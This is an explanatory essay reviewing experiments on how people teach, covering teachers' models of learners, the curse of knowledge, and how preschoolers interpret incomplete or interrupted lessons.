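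The model that best described the teachers' choices picks the evidence that most increases the learner's belief in the right answer. When 140 other people later tried to learn from the examples, their results closely matched the teachers' predictions. A teacher who only follows a rule for picking examples would have no obvious basis for such predictions, so this is some of the better behavioral evidence that teachers hold a model of the learner.

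The scans showed that activity in several brain regions rose and fell with how strongly the learner should believe the right answer after seeing the examples. These regions were the temporoparietal junction, behind each ear, and the middle and upper parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Earlier imaging studies suggest that people reliably use a network including these regions when they reason about mental states, according to *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs* by Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues.

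Activity in the theory of mind network does not prove that a person is reasoning about mental states. *How unexpected events are processed in theory of mind regions* (McManus, Dungan and colleagues, 2023) found that these regions respond to unexpected outcomes whether the information is about someone's mental state or only about their behavior. Suppose a region is active in 90% of tasks that involve beliefs and in 45% of tasks that involve only behavior. An observer who initially considered both kinds of task equally likely should be only 67% sure, after seeing the activity, that the task involved beliefs.

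The result from Vélez and colleagues is stronger than that, because the activity tracked a particular quantity through the task. But teachers should also feel more confident about examples that make the learner more likely to be right, so researchers can't easily tell from a scan whether a signal reflects the learner's belief or the teacher's own confidence. A scan also can't show that a region is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt the region, or find people with damage to it, and see whether their teaching got worse in the way the theory predicts.

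### Teaching without a model of the learner

Many biologists define teaching by its effects, so they would not start by looking for mentalizing. They count an animal as teaching if it changes its behavior only when an inexperienced animal is present, gets no immediate benefit, and so helps the other animal learn more easily than it otherwise would. Many psychologists instead define teaching by the intention to help someone learn. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) compares the two definitions and points out that only the psychologists' definition includes teaching that fails. Under the biologists' definition, the decimals lesson that left a pupil's mistake uncorrected does not count as teaching that pupil.

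Meerkats, pied babblers, golden lion tamarins and one species of ant all teach by the biologists' standard, while chimpanzees are a disputed case. Adult meerkats bring scorpions to their pups, usually dead or disabled ones when the pups are young and more live ones as the pups grow. The adults make this adjustment by responding to the sound of the pups' begging calls, which doesn't require any idea of what a pup can do. When the biologists Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe played recordings of older pups' calls to groups with young pups, the adults brought more live prey.

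The meerkats' rule works well in the wild because a pup's call changes as the pup gets older. The recordings separated the cue from the learner's needs, as the misleading networks did for people who used the reward rule. A rule can therefore adjust teaching to the learner very well, but only while the cue matches what the learner needs.

Human teaching is more flexible than this. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017) describes it as apparently unique in how many situations it covers and how closely it responds to what the learner needs. Researchers who define teaching by intention can reply that the animal cases are only "proto-teaching", a view discussed in *Introduction* (Pasquinelli and Strauss, 2018), an editorial on the building blocks of teaching. This reply preserves the claim that teaching needs mentalizing, but partly by defining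 teaching to exclude those cases.

Brandl, Mace and Heyes argue that human teaching is a cultural invention, like reading, which children pick up by taking part in lessons with older people. In their account, the child assembles the skill from abilities that serve many other purposes, including noticing how a beginner's performance differs from an expert's, learning which kinds of help are followed by improvement, and resisting the urge to take over. Mentalizing is one of these abilities but isn't central, and how much a teacher uses it depends on the local way of teaching.

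A teacher who relied on rules of thumb could still teach fairly well. Someone who happened to mix decimals of different lengths one year, and saw the class do better, would do it again, and might end up choosing examples as well as a colleague who had studied pupils' misconceptions. But that experience may not help with a new kind of mistake. The teacher would have to start again by trial and error, while the colleague might work out what to show.

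The evidence for an instinct to teach comes mainly from children in industrialized societies. According to Brandl, Mace and Heyes, three-year-olds mostly teach by demonstrating and giving short commands, while five- and six-year-olds explain more and pay more attention to what the learner understands. When asked how they know that another child has learned a game, three-year-olds tend to give answers like "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" Four- and five-year-olds are more likely to mention how well the other child played. These changes accompany a growing understanding that other people can have false beliefs. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (2016) reports that several cognitive psychologists take findings like these as a sign that teaching is part of human nature.

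*The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality* (2026) measured the link between mentalizing and teaching in Chinese families with two children. The teaching child's score on theory-of-mind tests accounted for 48% of the variation in that child's use of cognitive teaching strategies in a mathematics and spatial task, and 44% in a language task. For praise and other positive feedback, the figures were 30% and 17%. The sample was small, and children who are older or more fluent might do better on both the tests and the teaching.

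Teaching could also improve theory of mind, rather than the reverse. *Children’s developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection* reports tentative evidence that training preschoolers in teaching improved their theory of mind. If that result holds up, a correlation between the two skills would fit the view of Brandl, Mace and Heyes as well as it fits their opponents' view.

### Which view the experiments favor

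*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes traditional explanations for confusing what teaching is for with how teachers do it, and so overlooking simple mechanisms. The network experiments support this criticism for people as well as for animals. Some adults in the experiments taught by rules of thumb, and where the rules fit the networks, their advice was as good as anyone's. Teaching, even good teaching, therefore does not require reasoning about learners' minds.

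Rules of thumb alone can't explain the experiments either. The reward rule can't explain the people in the higher cluster, or why marking what a learner might not know improved later choices when marking large rewards didn't. The best human teachers use the learner's route when the obvious cue is misleading.

It is harder to say whether teachers use the learner's route to infer what the learner knows. A teacher could instead find the best route, look for the point where the learner left it, and reveal the link there. This only requires comparing two routes, not considering what anybody knows, and is close to the error-spotting that Brandl, Mace and Heyes have in mind. In the small network above, this teacher would make the Bayes-optimal choices, revealing the link from the start to B when the learner went through A, and the link from B to E when the learner went through B to F. None of the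 rules of thumb that the researchers compared uses the learner's route, so some of the people whom the Bayes-optimal model describes best may have been doing something like this.

A different network could distinguish the Bayes-optimal teacher from the teacher who compares routes. Suppose two links lead into a valuable circle and only one leads out, and the learner passes by without entering. The learner probably doesn't know about the link out, because otherwise they would have to be unaware of both links leading in. The Bayes-optimal teacher would therefore reveal the link out, while the teacher who compares routes would reveal a link in.

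The task also requires an easy kind of mentalizing, since its learners lack some true facts but never believe anything false. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) use simulations to argue that someone with limited mental resources often does best by tracking which facts another person knows, without representing the content of that person's beliefs. Simulated agents that do this tend to make mistakes in the same cases as young children and other primates. A teacher could do very well on the networks this way. But the pupil who thinks that 4.63 is larger than 4.8 has a false rule, and a teacher could not predict that pupil's next wrong answer from a list of the true facts the pupil lacks. The network experiments don't show how many of the people in the higher cluster could have made that prediction.

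The network results are even weaker evidence about where the ability comes from. Fifteen rounds of practice changed how adults taught, which fits the view that teaching is a learned skill. But people also adjust how they use abilities they were born with, and adults who have spent years in classrooms are poor evidence about instinct. The comparisons between societies that Brandl, Mace and Heyes rely on are more relevant to this question than any of the network results.

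## Experiments in which confident teachers fail

Outside the laboratory, teachers aren't told which answers a learner is considering, so they often have to guess. Aboody and colleagues designed a task in which teachers have to make this guess, but which is simple enough that researchers can use a model to help explain why the teaching fails.

### Twenty teachers and a machine

The task uses pictures of a machine and five blocks, A to E. The machine turns on whenever B and E are both on top of it, and the other blocks make no difference. The researchers told 20 adults this rule and asked each for 3 to 20 different examples that would teach it to someone else. An example shows some blocks on the machine and whether the machine is on. The researchers also told the teachers that the learners would know nothing about how the machine worked.

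The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, and only two stopped at the minimum of three. They rated their confidence that a learner would get the rule at an average of 6.05 out of 7, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples, making 200 learners in all. They predicted whether the machine would turn on for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks, and explained in words how it worked. Only half made at most one mistake in their predictions. The other half were right 70.6% of the time. The researchers see this as a sign of partial learning because it is better than chance, but these learners may have learned very little. Only 8 of the 31 combinations include both B and E, so a person who answered "off" every time would have been right 74% of the time.

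*NSF GRFP Research Plan Fall 2016* (Aboody, 2016) describes an earlier pilot with a similar result, in which fewer than half of the 11 learners learned the rule.

In the main study, 104 learners explained the rule correctly. Another 42 understood that a certain combination of blocks turned the machine on but named the wrong combination, and 45 had the wrong kind of rule. Some of these 45 thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and some thought the blocks had to form an English word, which fits the teacher's most obvious example because B and E spell "be".

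### Poor examples or a wrong learner model

These learners might have failed because their teachers chose uninformative examples, or because the examples were informative but didn't address what the learners were thinking. To tell which, Aboody and colleagues gave each teacher's examples to a simulated learner and varied the set of rules it considered. Uninformative examples should fail even when the learner considers only a few simple rules. If the teacher's model of the learner was too narrow, the examples should work when the learner considers only those few rules but fail when it considers more.

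The smallest hypothesis space contained, by the researchers' count, 30 rules about one block, such as "B", or two, such as "B and E" or "B or E". With the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers, the simulated learner became more than 95% sure of the right rule. The researchers then added rules that mix "and" with "or", such as "B and either E or C", which brought the total to 120. The number of teachers whose examples made the learner this sure fell to 5. Adding longer rules that used only "and" or only "or" had made no difference, so the drop came from the mixed rules, not simply from the number of rules.

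A small calculation shows why. Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together turn the machine on, while B alone and E alone do not. "B and E" is the only simple rule that fits all three examples, but nine mixed rules about three blocks also fit them. A literal learner who initially considered all these rules equally likely would be only 10% sure of the right one. The table shows what the right rule and three of the nine others predict.

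| Rule | B and E | B alone | E alone | All blocks except E | All blocks except B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | on | off | off | off | off |
| B and either E or C | on | off | off | on | off |
| E and either B or C | on | off | off | off | on |
| Either C, or B and E together | on | off | off | on | on |

Together with the example of B and E turning the machine on, the examples in the last two columns would rule out every alternative in all of the researchers' hypothesis spaces. If the machine stays off with A, B, C and D on it, no combination without E can turn it on under any rule made from "and" and "or". If it stays off with A, C, D and E on it, no combination without B can.

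The simulation's failures with 120 rules are informative because the teachers could have done better. Any set of examples will fail if there are enough alternatives, but here three examples were enough, and the teachers gave eight on average. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers provided excellent examples but "fail to provide enough" of them. It seems more accurate to say that many teachers provided plenty of examples, but ones that suited a learner with simple ideas.

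It is still not certain that a wrong learner model was the cause, because the simulation can't distinguish between two kinds of teacher. A teacher who thinks only of simple rules has no reason to show four blocks when one will do. A teacher who does think of the mixed rules could still miss the four-block examples, because finding them takes some logic.

The simulated learner in the main analysis was pedagogical. A literal learner did somewhat worse. In the smallest space, it became 95% sure of the right rule with examples from 13 teachers, compared with 15 for the pedagogical learner. In the space of 120 rules, it did so with examples from 2 teachers, compared with 5. It also needed one more example on average.

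### The same examples for better-prepared learners

If learners fail because they consider more possibilities than the teacher expects, then narrowing those possibilities beforehand should make the same examples work better. Aboody and colleagues tested this with 200 new learners, who found out how two other machines worked before seeing the teachers' examples. One of three blocks turned on the first machine, and the second needed three of its six blocks.

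The new learners predicted the machine's behavior correctly 92% of the time on average, compared with about 85% in the first study. Their explanations changed more:

| Learner's explanation | First study | After seeing similar machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 104 | 150 |
| Wrong combination of blocks | 42 | 39 |
| Wrong kind of rule | 45 | 7 |
| Uninformative | 9 | 4 |

The examples were the same, so the improvement must have come from the learners. Scores also tended to rise most for teachers whose first learners had given the most explanations of the wrong kind, though this trend was not quite statistically significant.

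The number of learners who named a wrong combination hardly changed, which complicates the account based on the simulation. In the simulation, the problem came from rules that mix "and" with "or", and a learner who believed such a rule would be in this group. Both practice machines required one fixed set of blocks to be present, so the practice should have discouraged mixed rules as well as ideas about distance or spelling. Some learners may have joined the group while others left it. But the clearest evidence concerns ideas about distance and spelling, which none of the simulated hypothesis spaces included.

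Practice could also have helped by getting people used to this sort of puzzle. A group that practiced on unrelated puzzles would have tested this. The researchers also recruited the two sets of learners separately instead of randomly assigning people to practice or not.

The teachers were not asked in either study what they thought learners might believe. They may not have thought of the other rules, or they may have thought their examples had already ruled them out. Aboody and colleagues planned to find out by having teachers rate how likely learners were to consider various rules, then comparing the ratings with what learners actually thought. *When naive pedagogy breaks down*, the 2023 journal version of the work, repeats in its subtitle the conclusion that adults misrepresent learners' beliefs.

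### The curse of knowledge

The teachers' confidence looks like the curse of knowledge. In an early experiment on this bias, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, 1989) asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports written at the start of that year. Other students saw the same reports along with the actual earnings, and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. Everyone could earn money for accuracy.

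The researchers measured the bias as:

[estimate of the first group's prediction − the first group's actual prediction] ÷ [actual earnings − the first group's actual prediction]

Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 per share and the company actually earned $4.00. A student who thinks the first group predicted $3.50 has a bias of 0.5. A bias of 0 means the student has set the extra information aside completely, and a bias of 1 means the student assumes everyone else had it too.

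Students who knew the companies' earnings skewed their estimates of the first group's predictions towards those earnings, even though they knew that the first group had not seen them. Telling the students the correct answer after each company didn't seem to help, but only 13 students received this feedback and 19 did not, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Bias was about half as large among students who also traded assets that paid out according to the first group's predictions, but a teacher alone with a class has no such market to learn from. Camerer and colleagues attribute the reduction to the less biased students trading slightly more often, which moved prices in the right direction.

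The best-known demonstration is a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford University. According to the blog post *Music Monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019), people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize half of the songs, but the listeners recognized only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. If a tapper would recognize the song every time, the tappers' bias on Camerer's measure is (50 − 2.5) ÷ (100 − 2.5), or 0.49.

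Pamela Hinds found a similar bias in predictions of how long beginners would take to learn a skill. In her experiment, according to the training company OpenSesame, people predicted how long someone who had never used a cell phone would need for tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time.

Results like Hinds's may arise because experts have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. Forgetting can't explain the block machine results, because those teachers had learned the rule only minutes earlier. But they had never had to work it out themselves, so they had no wrong guesses of their own to remember.

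Another explanation is that knowing the answer changes which clues seem important. Camerer and colleagues give the example of Diamond Shamrock, which earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report the students read mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. To someone who knows that earnings rose by about 30 cents, this remark seems like an obvious clue. The first group had no particular reason to focus on it. Similarly, a teacher who knows that B and E matter may look at a picture of the machine and see only which blocks are on it, while a learner also notices how far apart they are.

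Some overestimation is reasonable. A person who treats every possible share of people knowing a fact as equally likely, and then finds that they know it themselves, should expect two-thirds of other people to know it. This doesn't justify overestimation by Camerer's students, who knew that the others lacked the figure, or by people who have only just learned a fact in an experiment. Participants in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, for example, studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The paper separates the accuracy of the overall estimate from the ability to tell which questions are harder. A teacher who overestimates a class by the same amount on every topic could still choose the right topics to spend time on.

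One version of the curse of knowledge has not held up well. In a false-belief task, people predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported that adults were more likely to let their own knowledge affect these predictions when it made the wrong answer seem plausible. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size originally reported. An experiment the size of the original would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. According to the replication record in FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, a later student replication failed, which is unsurprising if the estimate is right. These results concern a subtle influence on reasoning about false beliefs, so they don't cast much doubt on a gap as large as the one Newton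 found.

A more serious limitation for the study of teaching is that the classic experiments measured people's predictions, not their choices of examples. Newton's tappers were badly overconfident, but a tapper whose predictions were perfectly accurate could still only have tapped the rhythm. The block machine experiment is better evidence that misjudging learners leads to worse teaching, because its teachers could have chosen much better examples.

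### When teacher and learner see different things

Everyone in the block experiment saw the same five blocks, but teachers and learners can also perceive the material differently, and in particular disagree about which things are similar. Representational alignment is the degree to which they agree about this. Suppose six items lie in a row, the first three belong to one group and the last three to another, and a learner has to find this out. The learner gives each item the label of the nearest labeled one, so seeing the labels of items 2 and 5, which are in the middle of their groups, is enough to get everything right. But a teacher who sees the row in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 will think that items 1 and 4 are in the middle. If the teacher labels those two, both labels are true, but the learner will put item 3 in the wrong group because it is closer to 4 than to 1.

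Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, studied this problem with 480 people taught by a computer program. Each person saw a grid of either blank cells or dinosaur drawings. The program revealed the label of one item in each category, and the person labeled the rest. The researchers misaligned the program by shuffling the items on its own copy of the grid before it chose what to reveal.

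People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher with an alignment of 0.3 and no errors did about as well as one with an alignment of 0.8 that got 40% of the labels wrong. This suggests that seeing things as the learner does can make up for many of a teacher's errors.

But all 480 people in the experiment saw correct labels, so nobody learned from a teacher that made errors. To simulate a teacher with an error rate of 40%, the researchers randomly changed 40% of the labels in the answer key and marked people's answers again. If people with a well-aligned teacher labeled 80% of the items correctly and there were four categories, they would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 51%, against the altered key. The comparison therefore shows that people with the poorly aligned teacher scored a little under two-thirds as well as people with the well-aligned one. That is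 a large effect of alignment, but it doesn't show how people respond to false labels. Seeing a false label could lead a learner to mislabel every item near it. The researchers did use teachers with false beliefs in simulations where the learners were also programs, and found a similar trade-off.

The experiment also had an unplanned mismatch. The researchers' program assumed that people would give each item the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. This worked fairly well when each category filled a quarter of the grid. When each category was a column, many people didn't expect this pattern, and some tiled the grid in various ways instead. With blank cells in columns, the link between alignment and learning was not statistically significant. A teacher can share the learner's view of which items are similar and still be wrong about what the learner will do with a label.

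Sucholutsky and colleagues also simulated a school in which each student went to the teacher with the best predicted combination of accuracy and alignment. In one version, students scored 38% on average, compared with 37% when everyone went to the most accurate teacher and 33% when they were assigned at random. The best possible assignment would have raised the average to 43%. Alignment clearly mattered, but the researchers' estimates of it were not accurate enough to gain most of the benefit.

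A teacher who can't see what the learner sees may do better to demonstrate than to explain. Sumers and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. The learner saw each object's shape and color, which determined how many points it was worth. The teacher saw the points, and some teachers also saw the shapes and colors. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

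| | Teacher saw shapes and colors | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone and saw only the shapes and colors also scored 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see these features didn't help on average. Teachers who saw the shapes and colors could write general rules, such as that pink is worth a lot. The others referred to positions, such as the top left corner being best, or to what the learner had just done. Their messages were little use in the next round, when the objects were in different places.

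Demonstrations didn't depend on what the teacher could see, because most teachers played for the highest score and left the learner to work out why. But in larger experiments that Sumers and colleagues published in 2023, with 208 and 284 pairs, messages conveyed complicated rules better than demonstrations did, as long as the teacher could see the features that the rules were about. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. With rules of medium complexity, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy while their learners found it hard, so these teachers could easily become overconfident.

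The teachers who saw only points in the 2020 game probably knew that the learner could see something they couldn't, because they had played a practice round with the shapes and colors. Their messages failed because the teachers lacked information, whereas the teachers of the block machine seem to have failed because they didn't realize they were missing any.

### Whether the failures come from the task

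The participants in the block experiment were online volunteers, who may not have tried very hard, but most of the teachers gave many more examples than they had to, and learners' performance depended on which teacher's examples they saw. Inattentive learners can't explain most of the failures, because 75% of the second set of learners, from the same website, explained the rule correctly. A bigger concern is that the experiment had only 20 teachers and one rule, so the share of teachers whose examples were good enough could be quite different in another sample or with another machine. The website may also have kept teachers from giving certain examples. If they couldn't choose where the blocks went, for instance, they couldn't directly show that distance didn't matter.

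These people were not necessarily bad teachers in general. Human teachers did better than a model in the necklace experiment by Ham and colleagues, but the learners there knew what kind of pattern to look for. This removed much of the uncertainty that caused the teachers of the block machine to fail.

Real teachers can also ask questions, which nobody in the block experiment could do. But a narrow question reveals a mistake only if the mistake would change the learner's answer. Asking whether A, B and E together would turn on the machine would expose a learner who thinks the blocks must spell a word, but not one who believes the rule is "B and either E or C", because that rule gives the right answer for those blocks. An open question, such as how the learner thinks the machine works, could expose both mistakes, and the learners' written explanations did reveal such mistakes to the researchers.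 Even so, Aboody and colleagues cite earlier research in which tutors could question their students freely and still overestimated what the students knew.

Aboody and colleagues themselves raise the objection that most changes the interpretation. Their simulated learner starts with a complete list of rules and crosses them off, while real learners probably think of rules as they go along. If so, some wrong ideas come from the lesson itself. A learner might never have thought about spelling until the teacher showed B and E side by side. The teacher's mistake would then be failing to foresee what an example might suggest, and the order of the examples would matter as well as the choice. Beginning with all five blocks on the machine might have kept the idea of spelling from coming up.

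## Experiments on how children interpret a teacher's choices

In the die problem, a teacher who forgot to mention 6 could mislead a learner with a true example. A teacher who shows only part of what a toy does might mislead a child in the same way.

### A toy that did four things

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested this with 85 preschoolers at a science museum, most of them four or five years old. They built a toy from colored plastic pipes that did four things, none of them obvious. A yellow tube squeaked when pulled out of a purple one. A blue tube lit up at one end when someone pressed a button hidden in the other. A pad played musical notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed a reversed image of the child's face.

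Each child saw the toy in one of four ways:

- **Lesson:** The experimenter promised to show how the toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak again.
- **Interrupted lesson:** The experimenter did the same, but then remembered an urgent task and broke off.
- **Accident:** The experimenter claimed to have just found the toy, seemed to make it squeak by mistake, and tried it again.
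- **No demonstration:** The experimenter only admired the toy.

The experimenter then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

| Average per child | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent playing | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
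| Other functions found, out of three | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Children who had the full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because it had the same words, friendly manner and two squeaks, so the phrase "This is how my toy works!" can't explain the whole difference.

The statistical test compared the lesson group with the average of the others. Bonawitz and colleagues also took a significant result to mean that the other groups were alike, which this test can't show. Playing time is the weakest of the four measures, since children who saw the accident stopped playing almost as soon as those who had the lesson.

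### Why one function comes to mean only one

A helpful teacher who knows that a toy does four things would normally show all four, so a child can assume that the toy does only what the teacher shows.

Suppose a child thinks there is a 30% chance that the toy does more than one thing, and the teacher shows one function and stops. A teacher would always do this if the toy had only one function, while a helpful teacher with more to show might do it one time in ten. Weighting these by the child's initial beliefs gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 for one function and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for more, so the chance that the toy does more falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. The chance stays at 30% if someone unfamiliar with the toy finds the function by accident, because they would be just as likely to find a single function either way. It also stays at 30% if the teacher is interrupted after showing one function, since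 even a teacher with four functions to show has to begin with one.

The argument depends on whom the teacher is teaching. In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, some children were taught directly, and others watched from about two meters away as the experimenter taught another child or their own parent. A last group saw the experimenter make the toy squeak for fun. Children who were taught directly tried an average of 3.1 kinds of action, compared with 3.9 for those who overheard another child's lesson, 5.3 for those who overheard their parent's lesson, and 5.1 for those who saw the experimenter playing.

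Bonawitz and colleagues think the children assumed that another child knew about as much as they did, so a lesson for that child would also be complete for them. A lesson for an adult might leave out things that adults already know. The children were equally likely to learn about the squeaker in both cases, which counts against the alternative explanation that they paid less attention to their own parent than to an unfamiliar child.

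The same kind of inference helps a learner whose teacher chooses well. Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, had pairs of students play a game with a row of three windows and a boat that filled one, two or three adjacent windows. One student saw the whole boat and uncovered two windows, and the other guessed whether the third held boat or water. A helpful partner shows a three-window boat by uncovering its two ends, as in the three-place version of the rectangle game, so a learner who sees boat in the left and middle windows can guess that the third holds water.

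Learners guessed correctly 87% of the time when they knew their partner wanted to help, and 51% when they knew the partner wanted to trick them. Other learners, who didn't know their partner's aim, scored 80% with helpful partners and 46% with deceptive ones. The 80% and 46% figures leave out about a third of the pairs, who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. Most of the gap between helpful and deceptive partners doesn't depend on knowing the partner's aim in advance. Helpful partners gave better evidence, and learners could partly work out the aim as they played, since they rated helpful partners well above deceptive ones.

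Children can infer a teacher's intent without seeing any new evidence. Bonawitz and Shafto found that children were more likely to change their answer when a knowledgeable person asked the same question again than when an ignorant person did. This makes sense if people who know the answer usually repeat a question because the reply was wrong. But a teacher who asks again only to hear the child's reasoning could lead the child to abandon a correct answer.

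### Later tests with other toys

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated three of the original conditions with Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy that, like the original, had four functions. Their study included 148 children in all. A lesson again limited what children explored.

In a new condition, the experimenter let the child play until the child found one function, then took the toy away and said "This is how this toy can be played with!" When these children got the toy back, they spent a lot of time on the function they had found, but they didn't explore less. This fits the inferential explanation, because the child had picked the function, so the adult's silence about other functions was little evidence that the toy had none.

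The comparison with the lesson group is slightly unfair because the researchers replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function by themselves, which removed some of the least active children from the groups that explored first. A better comparison is with children who also found a function but heard only "Super". The extra sentence did not seem to limit exploration relative to them either.

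An online version of the experiment did not reproduce the effect found with real toys. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, showed 114 children aged three to seven recordings of teachers with virtual toys. The children aimed 18% of their clicks at the demonstrated function after a lesson and 20% after an accident, a small but statistically significant difference in the opposite direction from the one expected. One possible reason is that children wondered why anyone would share a recording of an accident. The task also had a 90-second limit, and every child saw both kinds of demonstration. The result is a reason not to assume that recorded lessons have the same effect as live ones, though it doesn't cast much doubt on the results with real toys.

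Teaching can still be worthwhile even where the effect is real. A thorough teacher would have shown the museum children all four functions, and they would have learned more than any group did by playing. The effect is a drawback when the teacher knows, or has time to teach, only part of the answer. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting children explore before the lesson in such cases. Zsoldos and Király also cite evidence that a teacher can use an open question to point children towards something without limiting what else they try.

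### How children judge a teacher who leaves things out

A learner who can recognize an incomplete lesson has some protection against it. In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), children first watched a video of an adult discovering everything a toy did. A puppet who claimed to know all about the toy then taught another puppet, Elmo, one function. One toy had only that function, while another had three more that the puppet left out. Children rated how well each puppet had taught on a scale from 0 to 20.

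| Age and order | Complete teacher | Teacher who left things out |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7, complete teacher first | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7, incomplete teacher first | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 5, complete teacher first | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5, incomplete teacher first | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4, complete teacher first | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4, incomplete teacher first | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The older children rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever lesson they saw first. The younger ones did so only if they had already seen a complete lesson. Gweon and Asaba think that younger children have trouble imagining what else the teacher could have shown. It didn't help them to first rate a puppet who had named familiar objects correctly, so judging just any good teacher beforehand wasn't enough. But when 32 four-year-olds watched both lessons before choosing the better teacher, 23 picked the one who gave the complete lesson.

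Young children also tend to accept the sentence "the boy ate some of the cookies" when he ate them all, possibly because of the same difficulty. Both tasks require a child to compare what someone communicated with something more informative that the person could have communicated. A four-year-old can therefore conclude from a short lesson that a toy does only one thing, and still give the teacher the highest rating after learning that it does four.

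Older children also change how they learn from a teacher who has left out information. Gweon and Asaba describe a 2014 experiment in which a teacher demonstrated one toy and then a new one. Children explored the new toy more widely if the teacher had left out three of the first toy's functions than if the first lesson had been complete. This protects them if the teacher leaves something out again, but they get less information from a teacher who has since become thorough.

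Whether an omission is a fault depends partly on what the teacher knew. In Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon's *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, 34 preschoolers rated teachers who demonstrated a toy with four functions. The children were more lenient towards a teacher who left out functions if the teacher didn't know about them. They also gave higher ratings for showing more functions, but not for showing more interesting ones. They may have done so well because they all first saw a complete lesson, which the experimenter told them was excellent teaching.

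*The effects of information utility and teachers' knowledge* (Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2022) made the evidence for preschoolers less clear. A Bayesian model predicted ratings by 1168 adults, who considered how many functions a teacher showed, how valuable they were and how much the teacher knew. Two experiments with preschoolers also fit the model, but a further attempt with 24 preschoolers did not replicate the result. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the number and value of the functions. Those who mentioned the teacher's knowledge when explaining their ratings tended to be better at taking it into account.

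A good lesson can also leave things out because the learner already knows them. For example, if only three of a toy's 20 buttons work, a beginner may need to see all 20 pressed, but someone who knows that most of the buttons are dead needs to see only the three that work. In *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, Gweon, Shafto and Schulz found that five- to seven-year-olds preferred the long demonstration for the beginner and the short one for the learner who already knew.

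### What children think the teacher thinks of them

In *Do You Know What I Know?*, Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021) tested whether 60 six- to eight-year-olds could correct for a teacher's mistaken view of them.

The children played a picture-matching game over a video call. The experimenter arranged for everyone to finish an easy set and fail to find any matches in a hard one. A teacher, who was really a recording, then appeared to look at a screen showing the child's results. For a third of the children, the screen was accurate. For the others, a supposed computer mishap made it show that the child had finished both sets or neither. These children saw the mistake but couldn't correct it, because a broken connection supposedly kept the teacher from hearing them.

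The teacher then offered three new games. Each match was worth 3 points in the game the teacher thought might not be hard enough, 4 in the one that seemed just right, and 5 in the one that seemed much too hard. If the teacher had overestimated the child, the "just right" game would be too hard.

Suppose a child expects to find 80% of the matches in a game at their true level. They expect 95% in a game one level easier and all of them in a game two levels easier, but only 40% in a game one level harder and 10% in a game two levels harder. If each mistake by the teacher shifts the games by one level, the child's expected points per match are:

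| Teacher's view of the child | "Not hard enough" | "Just right" | "Much too hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.85 | **3.20** | 2.00 |
| Too high | **2.40** | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Too low | 3.00 | 3.80 | **4.00** |

The children's choices moved in the directions these figures predict. When the teacher was accurate, 16 of 20 chose the "just right" game. When the teacher had underestimated them, 11 of 20 chose the game that was supposedly much too hard. When the teacher had overestimated them, 9 of 20 chose the easiest game, but 10 still chose "just right".

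Before the matching games, each teacher named two unfamiliar objects. The experimenter arranged the answers to make every teacher right about one thing out of three overall, so the children couldn't simply have been trusting a more accurate teacher.

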